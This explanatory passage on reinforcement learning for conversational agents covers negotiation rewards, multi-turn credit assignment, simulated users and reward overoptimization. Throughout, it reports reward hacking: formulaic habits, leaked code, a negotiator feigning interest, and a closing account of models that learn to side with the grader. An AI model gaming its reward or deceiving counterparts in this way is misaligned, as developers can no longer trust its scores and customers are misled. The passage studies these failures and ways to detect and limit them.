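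With this formula, even the worst contract scores higher than no deal. A real seller with other customers waiting would sometimes do better to walk away, but an agent would not learn to do so from this training. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, earned 0 for walking away and could lose points by closing a bad deal.

Tabacof and Joglekar tested every seller in the same 1,152 negotiations, against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The scores below are the deal part of the reward, without the two penalties. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

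| Model size | Untrained | Standard learning rate, 104 steps | Triple learning rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard rate, the gain from training rose with size, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. At the triple rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained most, so the standard-rate results don't show that small models can't learn to negotiate. The effect of size alone isn't clear, because the two smaller models have a different design from the two larger ones and each model had only one training run at each rate.

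The smallest model gained little at the standard rate because a drop in its deal rate, from 93.9% to 90.9%, nearly cancelled out a rise in its average utility per deal, from 0.469 to 0.496. When Lewis and colleagues' RL agent negotiated with people, it also got more utility per deal but made fewer deals, with a worse result.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504 when they played the seller. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525 before training and 0.601 after training at the triple rate, so only part of its lead over the other two models comes from the reward.

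Joint welfare shows where the sellers' gains came from. At the standard rate, the buyers' losses equaled about 90% of the two larger sellers' gains, and joint welfare barely changed. At the triple rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, so the trained sellers also found contracts with more total value. The reward was the same in both cases and didn't include the buyer's utility. A developer who watched only the seller's score would have seen little difference between the two versions of the 31-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.620 and 0.623.

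Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. It scored 0.473, the best result for that size, and its behaviour was much worse:

- In 91.6% of its turns, a fragment of the code for its offer leaked into the message that the buyer read.
- 53.4% of its turns began with "I appreciate".
- It sent 131 unfilled placeholders, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]".
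- In negotiations that failed, it kept making counter-offers without conceding anything.

The formatting penalty did little to discourage the leaked code. A program could still parse most of the affected turns and counted only 2.8% of them as malformed, so the average penalty was 0.0014 points. Nothing else in the reward depended on how the messages read. The seller's prose hadn't broken down as completely as the Facebook agents' English, but in both cases the reward was based largely on the outcome rather than the language.

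The gain also depended on the buyer, which does not show in the average over both buyers. Compared with the untrained model, the trained seller scored 0.112 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.012 lower against Claude Sonnet 5, though that drop was small enough to be chance. Both training buyers were GPT models, so the seller had probably learned tactics that work on that family. But with only one test buyer from each family, the difference could instead be specific to those two models.

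Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a reward computed by a program is still a proxy. The formula measured the seller's utility exactly, but only in deals with the buyers the seller met, and a company's real customers may respond differently.

### What points leave out

Negotiators care about more than the terms of a deal. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators about their own negotiations and sorted the answers into 20 categories. Negotiation experts grouped these categories into feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship.

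In the working-paper version, Curhan and colleagues report that half of the 103 participants listed no objective terms, such as price or delivery time. The rest rated these terms as no more important than the other things they mentioned, with averages of 5.38 and 5.31 out of 7 in business negotiations. Participants appeared to rate some personal concerns, including morality and being listened to, higher than the terms.

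The study defined a negotiation as any situation in which people must communicate with someone else to achieve a goal. That includes talking with one's father as well as buying a car, so the results probably understate how much price matters in a sale. People may also prefer to describe themselves as caring about morality. Even so, a reward based on price alone leaves out things that matter to many of the people an agent would deal with.

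How people feel about a negotiation can also predict how later ones go. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better about the first round got better results in the second, even after the researchers accounted for their financial results in the first. They were also keener to negotiate with the same person again, whereas their objective results in the first round didn't predict this. The feelings may not have caused the later success, since pleasant and skilful negotiators might do well on both. But a reward given in full when a deal closes doesn't account for whether the customer comes back.

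None of the rewards in these studies measure honesty. Lewis and colleagues' agent earned 10 points after pretending to want the books, and it would have earned the same if it had asked only for the hats and the person had accepted. A company might not want its agent to make false statements to customers, even though many people consider some bluffing acceptable in a negotiation. A reward based on the outcome can make such statements more common if they lead to better prices.

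Developers still have a good reason to use outcome rewards. Two psychiatrists can disagree about whether a reply is adequate, but not about whether a price of $35 is lower than $50. An agent also can't improve the price in a contract by flattering a judge. However people feel about the process, they usually want an agent that gets good terms, and the supervised agent of 2017 often failed to get them.

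A reward of this kind can also include explicit constraints. Liu and colleagues penalized the buyer for exceeding its budget. The untrained buyer did so in 10.35% of negotiations and the trained one in 0.10%. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the figures were 32.4% and zero.

Developers can include the other side's interests in the same way, but they have to decide how much the other side's points should count. If A's reward included a tenth of B's points, a split that gives A 7 and B 6 would earn 7.6, and one that gives A 7 and B 8 would earn 7.8. A would have a reason to prefer the second, although taking everything would still earn the most, at 10. A reward for equal outcomes would discourage taking everything, but 7 and 6 would score the same as 7 and 8, because the difference is 1 either way.

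Developers can also require a negotiator to be honest, but only some violations are easy to detect. A program could compare "I can go no higher than $30" with the buyer's actual budget and penalise the statement if it is false. Asking for four worthless books is harder to penalise, because a request isn't a false statement.

The effect on future dealings is even harder to score. A developer could have the same two agents negotiate several times and reward the total score, so that driving away a partner would lower the reward. But if the simulated partner has no record of earlier negotiations, or doesn't respond to how they went, the agent can treat it badly every time without lowering its reward.

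## Rewarding the whole conversation instead of the next reply

The negotiation agents learned from the result of a whole conversation, but developers have usually trained chat models on scores for one reply at a time. A reply that looks good by itself can make the rest of the conversation worse.

Suppose a customer writes "Book me a table at Luigi's for seven on Saturday," and Luigi's has two equally popular branches. The agent can guess the branch or ask which one the customer means. If it asks, it books the table in its second reply. A correct guess takes only one reply. A wrong guess takes five, because the customer complains and the agent has to apologise, find the booking, cancel it and start again. Asking therefore saves three replies when the guess would have been wrong and adds one when it would have been right.

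A judge model that reads only the first reply might score the confident booking 0.8 and the question 0.4, because the booking looks finished. The final reward could be 1 for the right table, minus 0.1 for each of the agent's replies.

| First reply | Immediate reward | Replies needed | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which branch | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Guesses correctly | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |

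Guessing earns an average final reward of 0.7, compared with 0.8 for asking, so training on the final reward favours asking, while training on the immediate reward favours guessing. If a guess is right with probability $q$, its expected final reward is $0.5 + 0.4q$, so the agent should guess only when $q$ is above 0.75. For example, if nine in ten customers mean the same branch, the agent should book that branch without asking.

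Human raters have the same difficulty as the judge. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that a rater can hardly tell whether a clarifying question beats a direct answer without seeing what the user says next. One remedy is to simulate the next turn before comparing the replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, found that training on preferences collected this way worked better for question answering than training on ordinary preferences.

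### Tasks revealed a piece at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models perform when a request starts out incomplete. The researchers split tasks, such as a word problem about making 60 snowballs, into pieces. A simulated user opened with the bare question and then added details such as the target of 60 or the rate at which snowballs melt, with at most one piece per message. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and summarising.

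Scores fell by 39% on average when models received a task in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the text did little harm by itself. With the pieces spread over several messages, the models could often still do the tasks. Their 90th-percentile score over repeated runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. They tended to attempt a full answer before they had the facts, and then to build on their own mistakes. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with the whole task at once.

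These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are no guide to current ones. The study didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that next-reply rewards caused the drop, although such rewards do encourage giving a full answer too early. Most people don't limit themselves to one piece of information per message, as the simulated user did, but two models also did worse when the researchers split the information into only two pieces. The simulated user was also easier to deal with than a real one in that it always supplied enough information by the end.

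### Which reply earned the result

The simplest alternative is a single reward at the end, applied equally to every reply. Suppose a GRPO group contains four conversations. The agent asks a question in the first two, guesses correctly in the third and guesses wrong in the fourth. The rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. The fourth conversation's reward is below the mean, so training makes all five of its replies less probable, including the apology and the correct rebooking.

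Working out which replies deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment. A rude reply in place of the apology would have led to an even lower reward, so the unfairness to the apology evens out, but only over many conversations. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, calls the single-reward method simple and robust but slow to credit important early steps.

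A developer could instead score every reply and take the mean. Baldo and colleagues did this when they trained their counselling model on up to four replies per conversation, and found that multi-turn training did not by itself stop reward hacking. The mean doesn't solve the restaurant problem either. If the judge gives 0.9 to a correct booking, the conversation with the question averages (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. The replies after a wrong guess might get 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, a mean of 0.76, because each step of the repair is polite and competent. Adding the scores would be worse, since the botched conversation would earn 3.8 and the efficient one 1.3.

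Discounting gives a reply credit for later rewards, but less for distant ones. With $r_k$ for the reward at reply $k$ and $\gamma$ for a number between 0 and 1, the credit for reply $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The agent could get a reward of 1 when it books the right table and 0 for every other reply, with no separate penalty for length. At $\gamma = 0.9$, asking the question earns 0.9 because the booking comes one reply later. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one $0.9^4 = 0.66$, for an average of 0.83, so asking is better. At $\gamma = 0.5$, asking earns 0.50 and guessing averages 0.53, so heavy discounting makes guessing better and brings back the original problem. Discounting also assigns credit only by timing, so a pleasantry just before the booking gets more credit than the early question that made the booking possible.

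A more direct method estimates how much each reply changes the expected final reward. In the first version of the example, an agent that asks half the time and guesses otherwise has an expected reward of 0.75 before it replies. Asking raises this to 0.8 and guessing lowers it to 0.7, so the question scores +0.05 and the guess −0.05. After a wrong guess, the expected reward has already fallen to 0.5, so a competent apology that leaves it there scores 0 and isn't penalized for the earlier mistake.

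One way to estimate these expectations is to continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply. Doing this at every turn soon takes too much computation, because four alternatives at each of five replies lead to 1,024 endings. Another way is to train a second network to predict the final reward from the conversation so far, but its errors can build up over a long conversation. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, avoids a second network for this reason. It instead combines a comparison of immediate rewards with a comparison of the rewards that followed each turn, which also requires no branching.

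If the simulated user keeps a record of its own mood, the program can also use that record to assign credit to each reply. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply for the change it causes in the simulated user's emotional state and relationship with the agent. This method needs no extra judge, but the agent may learn what pleases that particular simulator.

Shani and colleagues used a second network that made one prediction per turn. They trained a language model to teach a simulated student, using choices by Gemini Ultra, a larger model, between pairs of whole conversations. For comparison, they trained other versions on choices between single replies, made with instructions to consider each reply's effect on the conversation. With 3-billion-parameter models, Gemini chose the version trained on whole conversations 82% of the time. It chose a variant trained by comparing the model's own conversations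 with each other, without fitting a reward to the choices, 95% of the time. With models a quarter of the size, the figures were 55% and 72%.

Playing both replies out to the end before choosing between them did not close the gap. The researchers suggest that those choices reflected how the old policy would have continued the conversation, so they became misleading as the policy changed. No people judged the lessons, so the results show that the models learned Gemini's preferences, but not that a student would learn more.

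### Rewards that look ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied simulated continuations to a general assistant and then tested it with people. For a reply $m$ after the conversation so far, $h$, the reward is the average score of the whole conversation over possible continuations $f$:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h,\, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f)\big]$$

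The score $R^*$ adds task success to a judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the program simulates only a few turns ahead. Two turns gave a good balance between computation and benefit.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, while another asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. When only the solution was checked, both replies scored 0, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the rest of the conversation was taken into account, because the user's answer led to correct code.

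The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Training raised its accuracy on maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 12.5%. In the human test, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model. People also finished 10.4% sooner with it than with the original and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted version, which often asked needless questions.

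Asking questions is likely to help a model write a blog post from a rough idea. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the model trained for coding asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In the restaurant example, this would mean asking even when nine customers in ten want the same branch. The simulated users in training may have had an unstated requirement so often that asking nearly always helped.

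### How simulated users differ from people

Training an agent on whole conversations requires someone to reply to it many thousands of times, and developers usually prompt a language model to simulate this person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The table shows the share of the customer's messages with each feature.

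| Feature of the message | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and to suggest an alternative where a person would complain. GPT-5.2, as the agent, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% when general-purpose models played the customers. Simulated users also rated the conversations generously, which matters if those ratings supply the reward. GPT-5.1 rated the agent considerably more human-like than people did.

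Asking a simulator to behave more realistically may not help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated customers can also be too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that the customer in *τ-bench* ends the conversation only when its goal is met, so it can't decide not to buy. In a comparison with real purchase outcomes, the distortion was concentrated among people who eventually didn't buy. An agent trained only with such customers would have no reason to learn when persistence drives people away. Similarly, Facebook's negotiator learned to repeat its demands when it practiced with a frozen partner.

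Tests with simulated customers can overstate or understate how well an agent does with people. *Lost in Simulation* compared simulated customers with people in the United States on 18 retail tasks. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Part of this pattern comes from sorting the tasks by only five runs each, because an agent that failed a task five times through bad luck would do better on another attempt.

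The agent's success also varied between groups of people, which the average did not show. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted the second group's results less accurately. The researchers blamed the user for 62% of a sample of failures with people, but for 40% with simulated users. A developer who read only the simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on misunderstandings.

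### What simulated users do to rankings and training

Developers can still use an easy simulator to compare agents if every agent gains equally, as with a generous judge. Both of those studies used one main agent, so they can't show how much a ranking of agents would change. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 human conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. The best simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and message styles, and their ratings of assistants had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements. That is useful for a first selection, but assistants of similar quality could still be ranked in the wrong order.

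Rankings are least reliable when an agent has trained with the simulator that tests it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model after it had been trained to predict real users' messages. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

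| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the prompted user | Trained with the likelihood-trained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Likelihood-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants looked equally good with the prompted user. In a study with 283 people doing writing tasks, the assistant trained with that user beat the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance, so its 20-point gain in simulation brought people no detectable benefit. The other trained assistant beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons.

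A third assistant was trained with a prompted user simulator that had been given varied personalities. It scored lower than the first assistant with the plain prompted simulator (87.6 to 88.5) but higher with the likelihood-trained one (80.3 to 72.9). Larger prompted simulators did not produce significantly better assistants, but the largest likelihood-trained simulator did. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that likelihood training produced the most human-sounding replies.

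Training on human messages isn't enough for every task. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested matched people less closely than most general models did, probably because they couldn't follow the detailed *τ-bench* instructions. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combined human conversations with people's own accounts of why they wrote each message, then used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing requirements partway through. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is a stronger test than reusing the training simulator, but it still used simulated users rather than people.

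Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of people on *τ-bench* and with 82% to 84% of customers played by frontier models. The earlier study gave the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2 with people. If that figure was carried over, some of the gap exists because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2, rather than because simulated customers are easier than people.

### Checking a simulator before training on it

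A developer can run most of these checks with a few hundred human conversations, and should test the simulator on conversations that weren't used to improve it.

1. Give the same agent the same tasks with people and with the simulator. Compare success separately for easy and hard tasks and for different groups of users, because opposite errors cancel in the average.
2. Compare the range of behaviour as well as the averages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups similar behaviours into clusters and compares how real and simulated users are spread across them. A simulator whose messages are all of average length would match people's average and still fail this check.
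3. Make the agent confirm a wrong date and count how often the user objects. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulator that agrees with mistakes lets the agent earn approval without completing the task. Include customers who have a good reason to leave, too.
4. Rank several agents with people and with the simulator, then compute Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings.
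5. Do a short training run and test the result with a simulator built in a different way. If the gain shrinks sharply, as it did for the assistant trained with the prompted user, fix the simulator before continuing.

For the fourth check, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses a judge model to label the user's reactions. Acceptances and the end of the session count +1, corrections and rejections count −1, and requests to extend or redirect the work count 0. An agent with five acceptances, two extensions, one correction, one rejection and one ending scores (5 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.4. A user who gives up in silence also adds a point, which is a weakness of this score. The same judge labelled the real users' reactions used for the study's human ranking, so its errors could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

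### When real conversations are worth their cost

Laban and colleagues estimated the total cost of their simulations at about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per conversation. Wu and colleagues paid crowdworkers $10 per conversation, and the conversations averaged 28 minutes. At that rate, paying people for a training run of 200 steps with 512 conversations each, about the size of Baldo and colleagues' runs, would cost about $1 million, which few developers could justify for an ordinary assistant.

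Testing is much cheaper. About 160 conversations with people and 160 with the simulator give a four-in-five chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a gap as large as 64% success with people against 78% with the simulator. The conversations with people would cost $1,600, a small price for learning that a simulator is too easy before training on it. Telling apart two agents that succeed with 65% and 70% of people takes about 1,400 conversations each, or $28,000 in total. That is worth paying if the choice affects many customers, or if different simulators rank the agents differently.

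Some things, such as whether customers will give up or whether an agent works for speakers of a particular dialect, are hard to learn without collecting conversations with those people. The conversations can also be used to train a better simulator, which spreads their cost over every later training run.

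## Limiting optimisation and detecting a gamed score

Training can favour replies that a score overrates, as in the example of the judge that gave high scores to reassuring phrases. Best-of-$n$ selection, in which a program draws $n$ replies and sends the one with the highest score, can do the same without any training. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A reply that scores 3 points above average is then only 1.5 points better than average, on average, because half of its lead is error. The best-scoring of 16 replies would be about 1.25 points better than a random one, and the best-scoring of 1,000 about 2.29 points better. With this kind of random error, quality keeps rising as $n$ grows, but more slowly than it would if the score were exact.

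Quality starts to fall when replies become so unusual that a higher score no longer means a better reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If the longer answers in the data were always the better ones, a reward model can learn that longer is better without limit. Training then produces answers much longer than any that people rated, and at those lengths longer is no longer better.

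### An early measurement of the decline

Tracking this decline with human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model's replies against each one, and measured how the gold score changed.

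They measured how far the replies had moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$ with the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy $\pi$ favours replies that the starting model rarely wrote. For best-of-n selection it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n followed

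$$\text{quality} = d(a - bd)$$

where 0 is the starting model's quality, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors take over. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, quality peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and is back to zero when $d = 10$. Best-of-n would never get that far in practice, because $d = 5$ requires about 200 billion replies. A worse reward model with $b = 0.25$ peaks much sooner, at $d = 2$.

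| Replies drawn | $d$ | Quality if $b = 0.1$ | Quality if $b = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

With the worse reward model, choosing from 60,000 replies gives a worse result than choosing from 16. The reward model's score would rise with each row of the table, so a developer watching only that score would not notice the decline.

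Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - b \log d)$, with its own values of $a$ and $b$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

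The gold model was a neural network similar in design to the models that learned from it, so the general shape of the curves is more useful today than the numbers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the decline is better established than its exact form.

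### The KL penalty and early stopping

One response is to include a KL penalty in the reward, usually with the starting model as the reference:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if training has made a reply 148 times as probable, the penalty lowers its reward from 2 to 1.5. Averaged over the policy's replies, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, so the policy moves further from that model only while the reward rises faster than the penalty.

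Early stopping is simpler. The developer saves copies of the model during training (checkpoints), has people or an independent judge rate replies from each, and keeps the one with the best ratings. The developer can't choose the checkpoint by its reward, because the reward usually keeps rising after quality has peaked.

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. The penalty made the policy settle sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It did raise the reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the reward and the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

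A KL penalty can also discourage the wrong changes, because it measures how much the replies have changed, not whether they have become worse. Suppose an agent opens 1% of its replies with "Okay", and training raises this to 60% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is about 2.1. A slight improvement in word choice that adds 0.05 to the divergence per token adds 5 over a 100-token reply, so it is penalised more than twice as heavily as the repeated "Okay". If the starting model already flatters its users, the penalty also helps preserve that flattery.

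The choice of reference model also matters. GRPO, for example, limits the probability ratio between the current policy and a recent version of it, so the policy can still drift far from the original in small steps.

### Penalising habits as they appear

Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues published in October 2026, penalises particular habits instead of distance. Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to be encouraging, and it can add one penalty to a list, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once. A smaller judge model then checks every reply against the list. The training reward is

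$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x, y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the reply triggers penalty $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If a reply has a reward model score of 2 and triggers three penalties, its final score is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the checked replies trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues tried the method on counselling and on story-writing. In both, they trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps of 512 replies each. The counselling model wrote the next reply in real conversations, drawn from 10,000 anonymised samples. The story-writing model answered 12,414 prompts, and its reward model was trained on people's choices between stories.

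Separate benchmarks estimated quality. In MindEval, the counselling model talks with 50 simulated patients, and a judge model rates it from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge model rates 96 stories, and the total score is out of 100. The reward columns in the table show the reward model's average score late in training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Counselling, reward | Stories, best | Stories, final | Stories, reward |
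|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Early stopping would have kept the counselling model that scored 3.69, but the model trained with penalties still scored higher than that at the end of its run.

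Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90% of the counselling replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties that the other run had produced. They triggered more than four on average, compared with fewer than two for replies from the model trained with penalties.

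In one conversation, someone said that meeting their wife for ice cream after her dentist's appointment had made them smile that day. The model trained only on the reward took this for the couple's first date, asked about it, and offered two other topics. The model trained with penalties asked one question about the outing.

The habits also spread to the reasoning the models wrote before replying, even though the reward model never scored it. The story-writing prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning on them that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. Developers sometimes read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and formulaic reasoning is less useful for that.

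Dynalize can only penalise a habit that has already appeared. "Okay" spread equally fast in both counselling runs until a penalty covered it. The training loss in these runs also included a KL regulariser, which is similar to the KL penalty, but the habits still spread.

### Testing the gain from penalties

The benchmark is also a proxy, because GLM 5.2 wrote the counselling penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. Training may therefore have taught the model to give responses that GLM 5.2 rates highly. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judge the same conversations. Late in training, the advantage of using penalties was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as the judge, 0.46 with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

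One judge's preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but GLM 5.2 still played every patient, and the comparison includes no human ratings. One MindEval criterion also marks models down for repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which many of the penalties target. Scores differed most on that criterion (3.66 with penalties, 2.52 without). On the other four, scores were 0.19 to 0.35 points higher with penalties.

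Some penalties are a matter of opinion. One applies when the counsellor says unprompted that an exercise won't be a burden, which an anxious patient might be glad to hear. The reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, so a penalty like this lets a language model's judgement override theirs. A few psychologists could review 20 penalties quickly.

Correcting the reward model, which seems a more direct solution, did not stop the gaming when Baldo and colleagues tried it. They added about 15,000 pairs to the model's 30,000 training examples, each pairing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with a reply that triggered at least one. They then trained a new policy on the corrected model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the policy developed mostly different habits. The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared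 with 78.48% for the old one, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem with either model.

This doesn't show that retraining on fresh human judgements would fail, because the old reward model and the penalties had picked all the new pairs. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that it would help. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final quality is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single stage. This assumes that each new reward model is as good on the policy's current replies as the first was on the original ones, which requires new labels at each stage. Reflection collects such labels for Beam through fortnightly human ratings.

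Some of the same habits, including stacked questions and menus of options, also returned in Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn training, even though the reward model had access to earlier replies and might have penalised repetition.

### Several rewards at once

Adding more rewards might help, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, with a system that listens to speech and answers aloud. The system produced several answers for each turn of recorded telephone conversations. The researchers used automatic scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained the system on these pairs with DPO.

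A judge model scored the content of the answers. The UTMOS network estimated how natural the voice sounded, a speech recogniser checked whether the words were intelligible, and another network compared the voice's emotional tone with that of the person in the recording. The emotion column in the table gives the system's average rank among five systems, so lower is better. Each result in the second row comes from a separate model trained on the reward for that column.

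| Training | Content, out of 10 | Voice (UTMOS) | Word errors | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One reward at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, voice and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Training on all four rewards improved three of the scores but made the emotional tone worse than before training. Emotion pairs made up only 13% of the training data, which could explain a small gain but not a loss, so the other rewards were probably working against the emotion reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content judge favoured safe, generic answers, which leave less room for feeling. A developer who combined the four scores into one could easily have missed the drop in emotional tone.

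The evaluation used no human listeners. The study used UTMOS both to choose the training pairs and to test the trained voices, and the content judges used in training and testing came from the same family of models. The higher scores therefore show that training worked as intended, but not that callers would prefer the system.

### Models that learn to side with the grader

A verbal tic such as "Okay" can spread without the model representing its reward model at all. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader will reward in each situation and provide that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows its developers' wishes.

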